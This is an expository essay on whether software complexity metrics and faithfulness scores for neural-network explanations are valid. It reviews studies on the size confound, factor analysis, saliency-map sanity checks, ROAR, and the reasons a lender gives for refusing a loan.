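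The limit of 10 probably helped the metric spread as much as the formula did. According to *Software Metrics*, an overview of the field, the most significant benefit of metrics is that they inform managers' decisions. A manager who can't read the code can still see that a function scores 14 and ask for it to be changed. Shape of Code suggests, more cynically, that consultants need something to complain about that their clients can fix easily and cheaply. Splitting a function cosmetically takes a few minutes, and the next report shows an improvement. Some official documents also adopted limits on v, which gave companies a reason to calculate it whatever they thought of the evidence.

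The name "cyclomatic complexity" has helped to sustain the belief that the number measures how hard code is to understand. Fewer people might have believed this if McCabe had called it the "independent path count". An IBM explainer still presents it that way, on the grounds that an extra decision makes a program harder to understand. Landman and colleagues report that every available code-metrics tool, commercial or open-source, includes the metric. In their data, 97% of Java methods and 86% of C functions were already under the usual limit of 10, so most teams that adopt the limit will find that most of their code already passes.

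## Later code metrics and the attempts to validate them

In the 1990s many programmers moved to object-oriented languages such as C++ and Java, which divide a program into classes. A class combines data with the functions that work on it, called methods. A "customer" class might hold a name and an address, with a method for changing the address. One class can inherit from another, so a "business customer" class can start with everything a customer has and add a tax number. McCabe's metric scores each method separately and doesn't measure how classes depend on each other. Researchers therefore designed new metrics for classes, and this time they soon began checking the metrics against records of faults.

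### The Chidamber–Kemerer metrics

Shyam Chidamber and Chris Kemerer proposed the best-known set of object-oriented metrics in the early 1990s. The definitions below follow *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999).

| Metric | What it counts | Intended attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class (WMC) | The methods in the class, often weighted by their cyclomatic complexity | Complexity |
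| Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) | Steps from the class to the top of its inheritance hierarchy | Inheritance |
| Number of children (NOC) | Classes that inherit from it | Inheritance |
| Coupling between object classes (CBO) | Other classes that it uses or that use it | Coupling |
| Response for a class (RFC) | Its own methods plus the methods they call directly | Coupling |
| Lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) | Pairs of methods with no data in common, minus pairs with some, or 0 if the result is negative | Cohesion |

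Coupling is the dependence of classes on each other, and cohesion is the degree to which the parts of a class belong together. LCOM (lack of cohesion in methods) is the number of pairs of methods in a class that share no data minus the number that share some. A class with four methods has six pairs, so if only one pair shares data, its LCOM is 5 − 1 = 4. A class with 20 methods has 190 pairs, so its LCOM can be as high as 190. The maximum grows roughly with the square of the number of methods, so the metric is tied to class size by definition.

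The theory behind the metrics was that high coupling, low cohesion and deep inheritance make a class harder to understand, and that programmers make more mistakes in such classes. By 1999 the evidence was mixed. Studies had consistently found more faults in classes with a high WMC or RFC, but classes deep in the inheritance hierarchy had more faults in one system and fewer in another. Researchers usually tested one metric at a time and considered it validated if it had a statistically significant relationship with faults in the expected direction.

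### The size confound

El Emam and colleagues objected that class size could explain these results, just as length could explain the correlation between cyclomatic complexity and errors. They illustrated this with invented data on 220 classes, adapted from a textbook example in epidemiology.

| Classes | High coupling: faulty / not faulty | Low coupling: faulty / not faulty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
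| All | 91 / 19 | 19 / 91 | 22.9 |
| Large | 90 / 9 | 10 / 1 | 1 |
| Small | 1 / 10 | 9 / 90 | 1 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of a fault under high coupling by the odds under low coupling, so 1 means no association. Across all classes it is (91 × 91) / (19 × 19), or about 22.9. But the odds of a fault are 10 to 1 in any large class and 1 to 10 in any small one, whatever the coupling. Coupling appears to raise the risk of faults in the full data only because 99 of the 110 highly coupled classes are large.

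El Emam and colleagues then studied 174 real classes from a C++ framework for telecommunications software. Users had reported failures that the developers traced to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. The researchers estimated how much the odds of a fault change when a metric rises by one standard deviation, first from the metric alone and then with lines of code added to the model.

| Metric | Correlation with lines of code | Change in odds, metric alone | Change in odds, size included |
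|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | 0.88 | × 1.74 | × 0.80 |
| RFC | 0.88 | × 1.84 | × 0.73 |
| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | × 1.98 | × 0.97 |
| CBO | 0.46 | × 1.39 | × 1.02 |
| LCOM | 0.24 | × 1.33 | × 1.11 |

When the model included size, none of these associations was statistically significant. DIT had no clear relationship with faults even before this adjustment, and too few classes had children to test NOC.

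The study is stronger as a criticism of earlier research than as evidence that the metrics are useless. WMC and size are so closely correlated that 174 classes can hardly separate their effects. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about × 0.3 to × 1.9 for WMC's adjusted effect, which includes the original × 1.74. El Emam and colleagues also expected some metrics to predict defects in other data even after controlling for size. When they re-analysed 32 classes from a study by Cartwright and Shepperd, several design metrics did so, such as the number of states a class can be in.

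According to Tahir and Xiao (2021), a later study by Zhou and colleagues confirmed the size effect for most class metrics and recommended that researchers always control for it. Evanco (2003), however, argued in *Comments on "The Confounding Effect of Class Size"* that size does not come causally before many of these metrics, as a confounder must. For example, if a designer makes a class depend on ten others, the programmer may need 200 extra lines to deal with them, and those lines may contain faults. Coupling then causes faults partly by increasing size, so controlling for size removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

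Whether to control for size depends on the question. A manager who already has a line count can control for size to find out whether a coupling metric adds any information. A designer who wants to know whether reducing coupling would prevent faults can't rely on the size-adjusted figure, for the reason Evanco gives, or on the unadjusted figure, for the reason El Emam gives.

### Partial correlation

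A simple way to control for size is partial correlation. One predicts the metric x from size z, predicts the outcome y from size as well, and then correlates the two sets of prediction errors. The result can be calculated from the three ordinary correlations:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose a metric correlates 0.39 with the effort of maintaining a program and 0.87 with the program's size, and size correlates 0.42 with effort. The partial correlation between the metric and effort, controlling for size, is (0.39 − 0.87 × 0.42) / 0.447, or about 0.05. A second metric that also correlates 0.39 with effort but only 0.30 with size would have a partial correlation of 0.30. The two metrics predict effort equally well on their own, but the first adds almost nothing to a prediction based on line count.

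The 0.39 and the 0.87 are real figures for cyclomatic complexity, from *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Xu and colleagues studied programs that send instructions in ordinary English, called prompts, to a language model and act on its replies. Much of such a program's logic is in prompts such as "if the input is ambiguous, ask for clarification", which code metrics don't measure. They tested 52 metrics of code, prompts and the links between them on 118 components from 18 open-source projects. Their signs of maintenance difficulty were the number of elements that programmers had fixed at least twice, the number of months in which the component was changed, and the number of people who had changed it. The table gives average correlations with these three outcomes.

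| Metric | Raw correlation | With size controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Halstead volume | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| RFC | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Share of prompt instructions that contain a condition | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Places where the code calls the language model | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Attributes that store memory or history | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Only 10 of the 52 metrics stayed significant for all three outcomes after the control, and 7 of the 10 were new. A "volume" score for prompts, which correlated 0.97 with the number of words, was among those that failed. Xu and colleagues concluded that a metric should count distinct things, such as the number of separate prompts, rather than the total amount of text or code.

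Cyclomatic complexity's average partial correlation of 0.06 combines a correlation of 0.19 with repeated fixes, just above the 0.18 needed for significance, and correlations of about zero with the other two outcomes. Repeated fixes are arguably the best sign of difficulty among the three, since a popular component may attract many contributors over many months without being hard to maintain. The metric's low average is therefore partly due to the choice of outcomes.

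The new metrics also need more testing. Counting the attributes a class sets up when it is created gave −0.20, while counting those it uses anywhere else gave +0.33, so a small change of definition reversed the sign. Xu and colleagues tried their metrics on 20 further components from six other projects. The two best partial correlations were 0.44 and 0.40, both below the roughly 0.46 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with so few components. They did not report that the number of calls to the language model, the second-best metric in the main study, held up.

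### Competing standards of validity

Controlling for size tests whether a metric predicts something, but a metric can fail in other ways. *Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation* (Kitchenham, Pfleeger and Fenton, 1995) describes several of these. Attribute validity requires the entity being measured to have the attribute, and unit validity requires the unit to suit that attribute. Instrument validity requires a sound and properly calibrated measuring tool. Protocol validity requires everyone to measure in an agreed way. For example, people measure height from the feet to the top of the head, not to a raised hand.

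These distinctions help locate a fault. If a tool miscounts the decisions in a function, its developer can correct the tool. If two teams disagree about whether "and" counts as a decision, they can agree on a protocol. But if programmers don't agree that functions have a single attribute called complexity, improving the tool or the protocol won't help.

Kitchenham and her co-authors also held that the properties used to define a measure should not dictate its scale type. They therefore rejected Weyuker's requirement that adding code never lowers a score, because "lower" has no meaning on a nominal scale. Morasca, Briand, Weyuker and two colleagues replied in *Comments on "Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation"*, calling this restriction on properties inappropriate. They seem right about complexity, because asking which of two programs is more complex already assumes an order.

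By 2010, researchers had proposed far more criteria for validating software metrics than any one metric could meet. Meneely, Smith and Williams (2010), in *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*, selected 20 papers from 2,288 search results and found 47 different criteria in them. Eight of the papers required a metric to predict some outcome, and six required it to satisfy the representation condition. Only one required a metric to stay correlated with quality after controlling for confounders such as size, and only one required that programmers be unable to manipulate it. Some criteria contradict each other. For example, Fenton argued that complexity scores must be additive, while Briand and colleagues argued that they need not be. None of the papers offered a set of criteria sufficient to call a metric valid.

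Meneely and colleagues traced the disagreement to two views of what metrics are for. On the goal-driven view, a metric is good enough if it helps a particular project make decisions, even if it fails some theoretical tests. On the theory-driven view, a metric should improve our understanding of software, and researchers should drop one that fails the representation condition. They advised researchers to choose criteria that fit the metric's intended use. This is sensible for a team that uses its metric only internally, but it allows the inventor of a metric to choose tests that the metric will pass. The advice works only if the inventor states the intended use before testing and other people use the metric only for that purpose.

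Much of this debate took place among specialists. In *Software Engineering Metrics*, Kaner and Bond (2004) complained that the literature rarely discussed construct validity simply enough for practitioners to apply. They also noted that an IEEE standard did not require validation for "direct" measures.

### Factor analysis of 63 class metrics

Researchers can also check whether metrics meant to measure the same construct vary together. Factor analysis uses the correlations among many metrics to find a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain those correlations. A metric's loading on a factor shows how closely the metric follows it. If a metric follows only one factor, a loading of 0.9 means the factor accounts for 81% of the metric's variance.

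Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026), in *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, applied this method to class metrics from three popular tools, Designite, JHawk and Understand. Of the 96 metrics the tools offered, 63 suited the analysis: 35 for size, 11 for inheritance, 11 for coupling and 6 for cohesion. The researchers explored the correlations in 1,279 classes of Apache Maven, a build tool for Java software. They then tested the resulting model on 22 other open-source projects, chosen at random from those that met their criteria.

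| Result | Number of metrics |
|---|---|
| Followed the intended construct in both stages | 24 |
| Loaded weakly on it in the 22 projects | 10 |
| Followed a different construct in Maven | 10 |
| Followed no construct closely enough in Maven | 10 |
| Left out because they nearly duplicated other metrics, so no conclusion | 9 |

The analysis produced six constructs instead of the four expected from the categories. Coupling split into how much a class uses others and how much others use it, and inheritance split into relations with the classes above and below. CBO counts uses in both directions, so it mixes two attributes that hardly correlate (0.23). A version of LCOM followed size instead of cohesion, as one might expect from how its maximum grows.

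RFC was the best of the traditional metrics in Xu and colleagues' test, but it dropped out of the factor analysis because the factors explained too little of its variance. A metric can evidently predict maintenance work without being a good indicator of the construct it was designed to measure.

The reported loadings support the 24 metrics less strongly than Arif and colleagues claim. Eleven of the 24 are size metrics, and all eleven count lines, statements or semicolons. The number of methods, a more distinct indicator of size, loaded only 0.36 in the 22 projects. The two remaining cohesion metrics are variants of LCOM from the same tool. Arif and colleagues warn that metrics this similar can create an illusion of convergent validity. One of the two had a loading slightly above 1, which implies a negative amount of error and can result from this overlap.

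The tools also gave different values for metrics with the same name. Lines of code loaded on size at 0.95 when JHawk counted them and 0.99 when Understand did, but at 0.39 when Designite did. Designite's figure for depth of inheritance correlated only 0.27 with JHawk's and 0.33 with Understand's. These discrepancies are large for quantities that should be easy to count, and in Kitchenham and colleagues' terms they point to a problem with the instruments or the protocol. A researcher who switched tools could get a different result for the same program.

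Arif and colleagues excluded cyclomatic complexity and all other metrics that score single methods from their analysis. For these metrics, a figure for a whole class has to be a sum or an average, and an average can hide one very complex method among many simple ones. They proposed to study these metrics later with a model that handles methods and classes together.

This leaves a gap in the argument for using several indicators. Tempero and Ralph want to combine several indicators of complexity. They think software researchers have wasted effort looking for the single best metric for each attribute, often by slightly changing an existing one. The near-duplicates in the three tools support that complaint, but the 2026 analysis did not test complexity. Arif and colleagues summarise an earlier factor analysis in which Munson and Khoshgoftaar sorted 16 complexity metrics into five groups, including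 control flow, size and data structure. If these are separate attributes, combining them into one complexity score would hide their differences, and a team would do better to report each one.

### Experiments with programmers

Faults and repeated fixes are only indirect evidence about whether code is hard to understand. The direct test is to give people code and see how they manage. El Emam and colleagues review some early experiments that tested whether inheritance makes programs harder to follow. Daly and colleagues found that people changed a C++ program faster when it had three levels of inheritance than when it had none. Two later experiments with Java programs mostly found the opposite. The researchers who ran the Java experiments explained the conflict by the number of methods a person had to trace to complete the task. That number correlated strongly with the time taken, and a count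 of inheritance levels is a poor substitute for it.

Simone Scalabrino and colleagues carried out a much broader test in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019). In 444 evaluations, 63 developers said whether they understood a Java method and then answered questions that checked their understanding. The researchers compared the results with 121 metrics of the code, its documentation and the developers' experience. No single metric captured understandability. Models that combined several did somewhat better, but not well enough for practical use.

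SonarSource, which makes tools for checking code, designed a metric called Cognitive Complexity specifically to measure understandability. It penalizes nesting, so an "if" inside another "if" scores 2, one inside both scores 3, and so on. McCabe's 25 "if" statements score 25 in a row and 325 when each sits inside the one before, but their cyclomatic complexity is 26 either way. Marvin Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested the metric in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020), using data from earlier experiments with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. Cognitive Complexity had an average correlation of about 0.5 with the time people needed to understand the code and about 0.3 with how difficult they said it was. The results for correct answers and physiological measurements were mixed.

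This is better evidence than McCabe ever had for his metric, but long code takes longer to read even when it is easy. A correlation with time therefore requires the same control for size as a correlation with faults.

In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (2021), Norman Peitek and colleagues used brain imaging to study what makes code hard to understand. They scanned 19 people reading short pieces of code and compared their brain activity, performance and ratings with 41 metrics. The metrics explained the results only to a limited degree. The length of the text was related to how much attention people needed, and the number of different words and symbols was related to the load on their working memory. The study provides little evidence about large programs, because it had only 19 participants and used short pieces of code. It does suggest that size is more than a confounding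 variable, because length may itself be part of what makes code hard to understand.

### What researchers accept and what programmers use

Researchers who study validation now largely agree that a correlation with faults is weak evidence unless it persists after controlling for size. Xu and colleagues call this control the accepted standard. They also cite a survey of 72 fault-prediction studies, in which ranking modules by length did at least as well as most of the sophisticated models. Researchers have reached no similar agreement on whether good prediction is enough to make a metric valid, or on whether complexity is one attribute or several.

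Everyday use of metrics has changed much less. *Qualities of Quality* (Champion, Khatri and Hill, 2021) examined 75 reviews of research on software quality and found doubts about the validity of common measures throughout. Several reviews covered "code smells", informal warning signs such as duplicated code or an overly large class. Those that checked the evidence found only a weak relationship between smells and poor quality, and sometimes smelly code was better. Researchers are now applying the old metrics to code written by AI. Arif and colleagues mention a 2026 study that used cyclomatic complexity to judge how understandable such code is.

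## Faithfulness scores for explanations of single decisions

Programmers can read the code that a complexity score describes, but an explanation of why a neural network turned down a loan application or labelled a photograph "frog" is only a hypothesis. A faithfulness score is supposed to measure how accurate that hypothesis is.

Most explanations of single decisions take one of two forms. A feature attribution gives every part of the input, such as each word of a review or each pixel of a photograph, a number for its importance. An attribution for pixels is called a saliency map because researchers usually display it as a heat map. A rationale marks some parts as important without giving them numbers. Keeping only the highest-ranked features turns an attribution into a rationale.

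### Three scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. A model's rationale is plausible if it matches those marks. But the model may have reached its answer from quite different words, so DeYoung and colleagues called a rationale faithful only if the model relied on it, and they proposed two scores for this. Let s be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, x the full input and R the rationale:

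sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the rationale alone supports the answer almost as well as the whole text. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model becomes much less confident without the rationale.

For attributions, Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). Let φ be the list of importance numbers and I a change that someone subtracts from the input:

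infidelity = the average over many changes I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The term φ·I multiplies each feature's importance by the change in that feature and sums the results, which gives the drop in the score that the attribution predicts. The square bracket is the actual drop. Low infidelity is good because it means the predicted and actual drops are close.

To see how these scores can conflict, suppose a model reads the review "wonderful, not boring" and gives a probability of 0.9 that it is positive. It also gives 0.9 to "not boring", 0.6 to "wonderful, not", 0.6 to "wonderful" and 0.1 to "boring". Here are two one-word rationales:

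| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| "boring" | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

"Wonderful" scores better on sufficiency, and "boring" scores better on comprehensiveness. Deleting "wonderful" matters less because "not boring" is enough to support the model's prediction. "Boring" alone supports the wrong prediction, but deleting it breaks up the phrase "not boring". An attribution of 0.2 to "boring" predicts that deleting the word will lower the score by 0.2. The score actually falls by 0.3, so this deletion contributes a squared error of 0.01 to the average.

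Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that infidelity can also conflict with both of the other scores. They built a model with four features and a score from 0 to 20, and compared three attributions of one decision. Each attribution's rationale is its two highest-ranked features.

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
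|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best on one score. The attribution at the top has zero infidelity because the changes in this example delete one feature at a time, and it lists exactly how far the model's score falls each time. It does badly on the other scores because they are computed by keeping or deleting two features together, and the effect of a pair isn't the sum of the two separate effects.

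Infidelity itself would rank the methods differently if the changes to the input were different. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing attribution methods can be seen as minimizing infidelity, each for a particular choice of changes. A researcher who chooses the changes before comparing methods may therefore have already determined which method scores best.

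### Borrowing reliability tests from psychology

Nobody has a correct saliency map to check a score against, but researchers can still check whether scores are consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, did this with methods from psychological testing. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used four methods to produce saliency maps for the collection's 10,000 test images. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a photograph without using the network.

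Tomsett and colleagues scored the maps in three ways. The first metric, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), replaces pixels from most to least important and averages the fall in the network's confidence over the steps. The second is a version of AOPC that starts with the least important pixels, so a small fall is good. The third, called "faithfulness", replaces pixels individually and correlates the importance of each with the resulting fall. They ran every metric twice, once replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour and once with random colours.

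They then treated each image as a rater who ranks the saliency methods. If a metric is reliable, the raters should agree. Krippendorff's alpha measures this as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement one would expect by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random rankings give about 0. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table gives the results, with AOPC after 100 replaced pixels.

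| Metric | Average colour | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| "Faithfulness" | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The best value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it falls to 0.37 without the edge detector. Part of the agreement between images came from the edge detector ranking low on most of them, which is little evidence about the real methods.

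A low alpha doesn't prove that a metric has a lot of error. One saliency method might really be more faithful for frogs and another for ships, in which case the ranking of methods should differ between images. Tomsett and colleagues did find that all the metrics depended on the class of image. But whatever the cause of a low alpha, a user can't rely on an average over thousands of images to decide which map to trust for the next one.

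The scores also depended on arbitrary settings, which is harder to excuse. When the most important pixels were painted over first, a method called gradient × input came top with the average colour, and another, SHAP, came top with random colours. When the least important pixels were painted over first, the ranking was reversed. Gradient × input came last, and the edge detector came top, although it is a null model that doesn't use the network at all. It rates large areas of even colour as unimportant, and painting over them in the average colour removes little information that the network uses.

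Tomsett and colleagues also found little agreement between metrics on how well a method had done on each image. "Faithfulness" and AOPC with the most important pixels first had rank correlations between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the saliency method. They cautioned that results from one network and one task show only that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Other researchers have since reused their tests. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of them to further metrics, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes training the network differently to make the rankings more consistent.

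### What happens when features disappear

The replacement colour matters because the network was trained on whole photographs, not ones with missing pixels. Its confidence may fall because it has lost information, or just because the picture is unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the fall comes from the second cause. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information was still there, and more than four fifths of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on damaged pictures.

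Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". A researcher computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the pixels it ranks as most important, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measures the networks' accuracy. Lower accuracy means a better saliency method. Hooker and colleagues tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

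In ROAR tests on three large image collections, three common methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than choosing pixels at random. Two other methods did far better than random. Both compute 15 attributions from noisy copies of an image; one then averages their squares and the other takes their variance.

Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs, but the score then describes a different network. Suppose a bird's beak and the green background both identify its species, and the original network uses only the beak. A map that marks the beak is faithful. Once the beak is deleted, though, the retrained network can learn from the background, so its accuracy hardly falls and the map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundant features cause this problem and that the retrained network is not the one being explained. They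 argued that when accuracy does fall, the original network very likely used the deleted pixels.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, gave a counterexample with two features, each decided by a coin toss, and a label equal to the first. An "explanation" that marks the first feature whatever the model does contains no information about the model. It still gets the best possible ROAR score, because deleting that feature leaves nothing from which to learn the label. ROAR measures how much the deleted features reveal about the label, so an explanation can score well using the data alone.

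Song and colleagues then blurred saliency maps without using either the network or the photograph. A standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They point out that blurring can't add information about the network. But it can remove noise, which makes the information already in a map easier to use, as averaging does for a coach's stopwatch times. A better score after blurring therefore doesn't clearly show a fault in the metric.

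Their comparison of two random deletions is more damaging. On photographs of birds, the retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half the area was deleted as scattered pixels, but only 28% when half was deleted as one randomly placed rectangle. Neither deletion used the network, so the difference can only come from the shape of the deleted area. ROAR evidently rewards compact maps. This may partly explain why two methods won in the original study, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that those two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods spread their deletions more widely. The blur improved scores on ROAD, a later variant meant to remove such confounds, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

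One can also train the model itself on inputs with missing features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from the company Guide Labs that learns by filling in masked words, so inputs with masked words are normal for it. The paper's definition of faithfulness requires that an attribution predict the effect of a deletion and that training has prepared the model for deletions of that kind. This seems the cleanest solution so far, because it tests the same network that makes the decision. It doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model that wasn't trained this way. They could train that model further on masked inputs, but the scores would then describe the altered model.

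### Random networks as null models

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced null models to this field, but to test explanation methods rather than metrics. Many researchers had judged saliency maps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector produces very similar pictures, so a map can look convincing without depending on the network.

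"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and recomputed the map each time. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change. Another test trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. In the paper's example of medical scans, an explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random can't have explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

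Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods, failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random, and the maps still correlated with the originals if one ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. When the comparison included that distinction, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture remains visible in their maps.

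Two later papers question the test. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the test's results depend on the data and the task. The paper uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the test because it marked the right object and its map clearly differed from a random network's. But in a photograph with a single object, a good map and a map of the edges may mark much the same pixels.

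*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the procedure itself. A method can do well by adding random noise to its maps, since noisy maps differ from each other whatever the network does. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves some properties of the network's internal activity almost unchanged, so a faithful map should still partly resemble the original.

These criticisms weaken the test because a noisy method can pass it and a method that responds to the network can fail. The test still refutes a method that produces identical maps for a trained network and a fully random one on a task where the two should use different features. It is not suited to ranking the methods that pass. Its general lesson has held up better than its verdicts on particular methods, and researchers who score circuits, the parts of a network said to perform one task, now use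 random networks too.

### Too many metrics, or too many meanings?

Metrics have multiplied since these early studies. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications on evaluating explanations automatically. They sorted more than 360 metrics into 41 groups, which cover faithfulness, simplicity, stability and other qualities. They also list 30 earlier reviews. The field still has no agreed standard for evaluation, and papers often present a few attractive examples instead.

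Shanklin and colleagues propose a way to compare the faithfulness metrics among these. They write each one in the form

faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(s(x), s(x′))]

where e is the explanation and x′ is an altered input. Three choices define a metric. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which someone runs the model. The assessment, ℓ, determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation, A, combines the assessments into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Here are five:

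| Metric | Comparisons | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with specified random changes | The score changes as the attribution predicts | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without random groups of features | Bigger falls for groups with more total importance | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large fall | None needed |
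| AOPC | Inputs without the top feature, the top two, and so on | A large fall | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Little or no fall | None needed |

The table shows that comprehensiveness and AOPC reward the same response and differ only in their comparisons. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme, because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues think the metrics disagree because the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but accuracy requires a definite claim, and highlighting a word doesn't specify one. It could mean that the word was necessary for the model's output or that it was enough on its own. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. People might also have rival ideas of faithfulness, as they do of fairness, or agree on exactly what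 to measure and measure it badly, but Shanklin and colleagues think that neither explains most of the disagreement. On this view, one should ask which claim people will infer from the explanation in a given setting, rather than which metric is correct.

### The reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test this idea in a setting where the law requires explanations to be faithful. A US lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Congress wanted this partly to discourage discrimination, since a lender that has to state its reasons is less likely to act on forbidden ones, and partly to help people correct errors or improve their applications. The official commentary on the rule, Regulation B, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually scored, and forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason.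 A plausible, harmless-sounding reason would therefore break the rule if it played no part in the decision.

The commentary doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one, and the company later filed a patent application for it. The method starts with an approved applicant's profile and switches the factors one by one to the refused applicant's values. It records how much each switch changes the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. These averages are called Shapley values, and the factors with the largest ones go into the notice.

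The result depends on which approved profile the applicant is compared with. The same applicant may fall short of an ideal customer mostly on income, but fall short of someone who barely qualified mostly on late payments. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the threshold, because the notice should tell people where they fell short of approval. One example in the commentary supports this by comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The commentary's other example compares the applicant with all applicants, so the law permits a profile near the threshold but doesn't require it. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for such a profile but illustrated their method with a much stronger one, at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

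The law gives even less guidance on factors that work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
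| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and recent inquiries. But if the lender's record of credit use is wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than correcting either of those, and the applicant wouldn't know from the notice to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. Suppose a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the rule would give neither factor any weight. The Shapley method divides a joint effect without counting it twice, but under the commentary lenders needn't explain how a factor counted against someone, so exact shares of responsibility aren't a legal concern there. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

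### Does disagreement show that the metrics are invalid?

Other researchers draw a harsher conclusion from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues that calls some metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". The reasoning, based on convergent validity, is that if two measures of faithfulness disagree, at least one must be measuring something else.

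For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, Shanklin and colleagues have the better argument. In the film review example, every probability was exact, yet the two scores ranked the rationales in opposite orders. Better measurement could not have made them agree, because whether a word is enough and whether it is needed are different questions. Each score can be a good measure for its own question, but this defence means that neither can be treated as a measure of faithfulness in general. Reporting "faithfulness: 0.8" without naming the claim therefore gives the reader very little information.

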